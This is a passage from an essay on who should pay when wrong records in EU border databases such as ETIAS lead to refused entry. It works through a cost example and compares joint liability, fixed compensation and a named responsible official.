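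Suppose an office enters 10,000 entry bans a year, 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong ban costs an innocent traveller €2,000. The total harm is €200,000 a year. A second check that costs €10 per ban and catches 90% of the errors would cost €100,000 and prevent €180,000 of harm, so it is worth doing.

| Who bears the travellers' losses | What the office saves by checking | Cost of checking | Does checking pay for the office? |
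| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The state that refuses entry | €0 | €100,000 | No |
| Both states, half each | €90,000 | €100,000 | No |
| The office, for every error | €180,000 | €100,000 | Yes |
| The office, but one traveller in ten claims | €18,000 | €100,000 | No |

In this example, an even split leaves the office with too little reason to check, even though it sounds fair. The last row is probably the most realistic, since few people will sue a foreign government over a lost holiday. Liability alone therefore won't keep the databases accurate, and somebody also has to audit the records. The ETIAS regulation requires national regulators to audit the National Units' data processing at least every three years.

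Joint and several liability, which the Syrian family asked for, would protect travellers best. It makes a body with a small share of the fault pay all the damages and then recover the others' shares from them. This is the usual objection to it, but states and EU agencies can afford that burden better than a refugee can. The harder obstacle is that jurisdiction is divided between EU and national courts, so legislators would have to let one court hear the whole claim.

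A fixed payment would avoid most lawsuits. EU airlines already owe passengers set amounts for long delays and cancellations, and border authorities could owe, say, €500 to anyone they refused because of a wrong record. Nobody would have to prove whose fault it was. If 10,000 people a year qualified, the payments would cost €5 million, or 50 cents for each of ten million ETIAS applications. But €500 is far too little for someone who lost a job, so she would need to keep the right to sue for more. It would also do little for an asylum seeker, who mainly needs the decision reversed.

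The last proposal is for an authority to make a named senior official responsible for each system. The official would have to understand the system's known faults, approve its threshold and staffing, and explain its failures in public. This would satisfy the tracing condition and ease some of the pressure on the officer at the desk. She would still answer for what she controls, such as refusing to listen to a traveller who says the record is about somebody else. The named official could also become a crumple zone, blamed for failures without having the budget to prevent them, so the job should go only to someone with the power to switch the system off.
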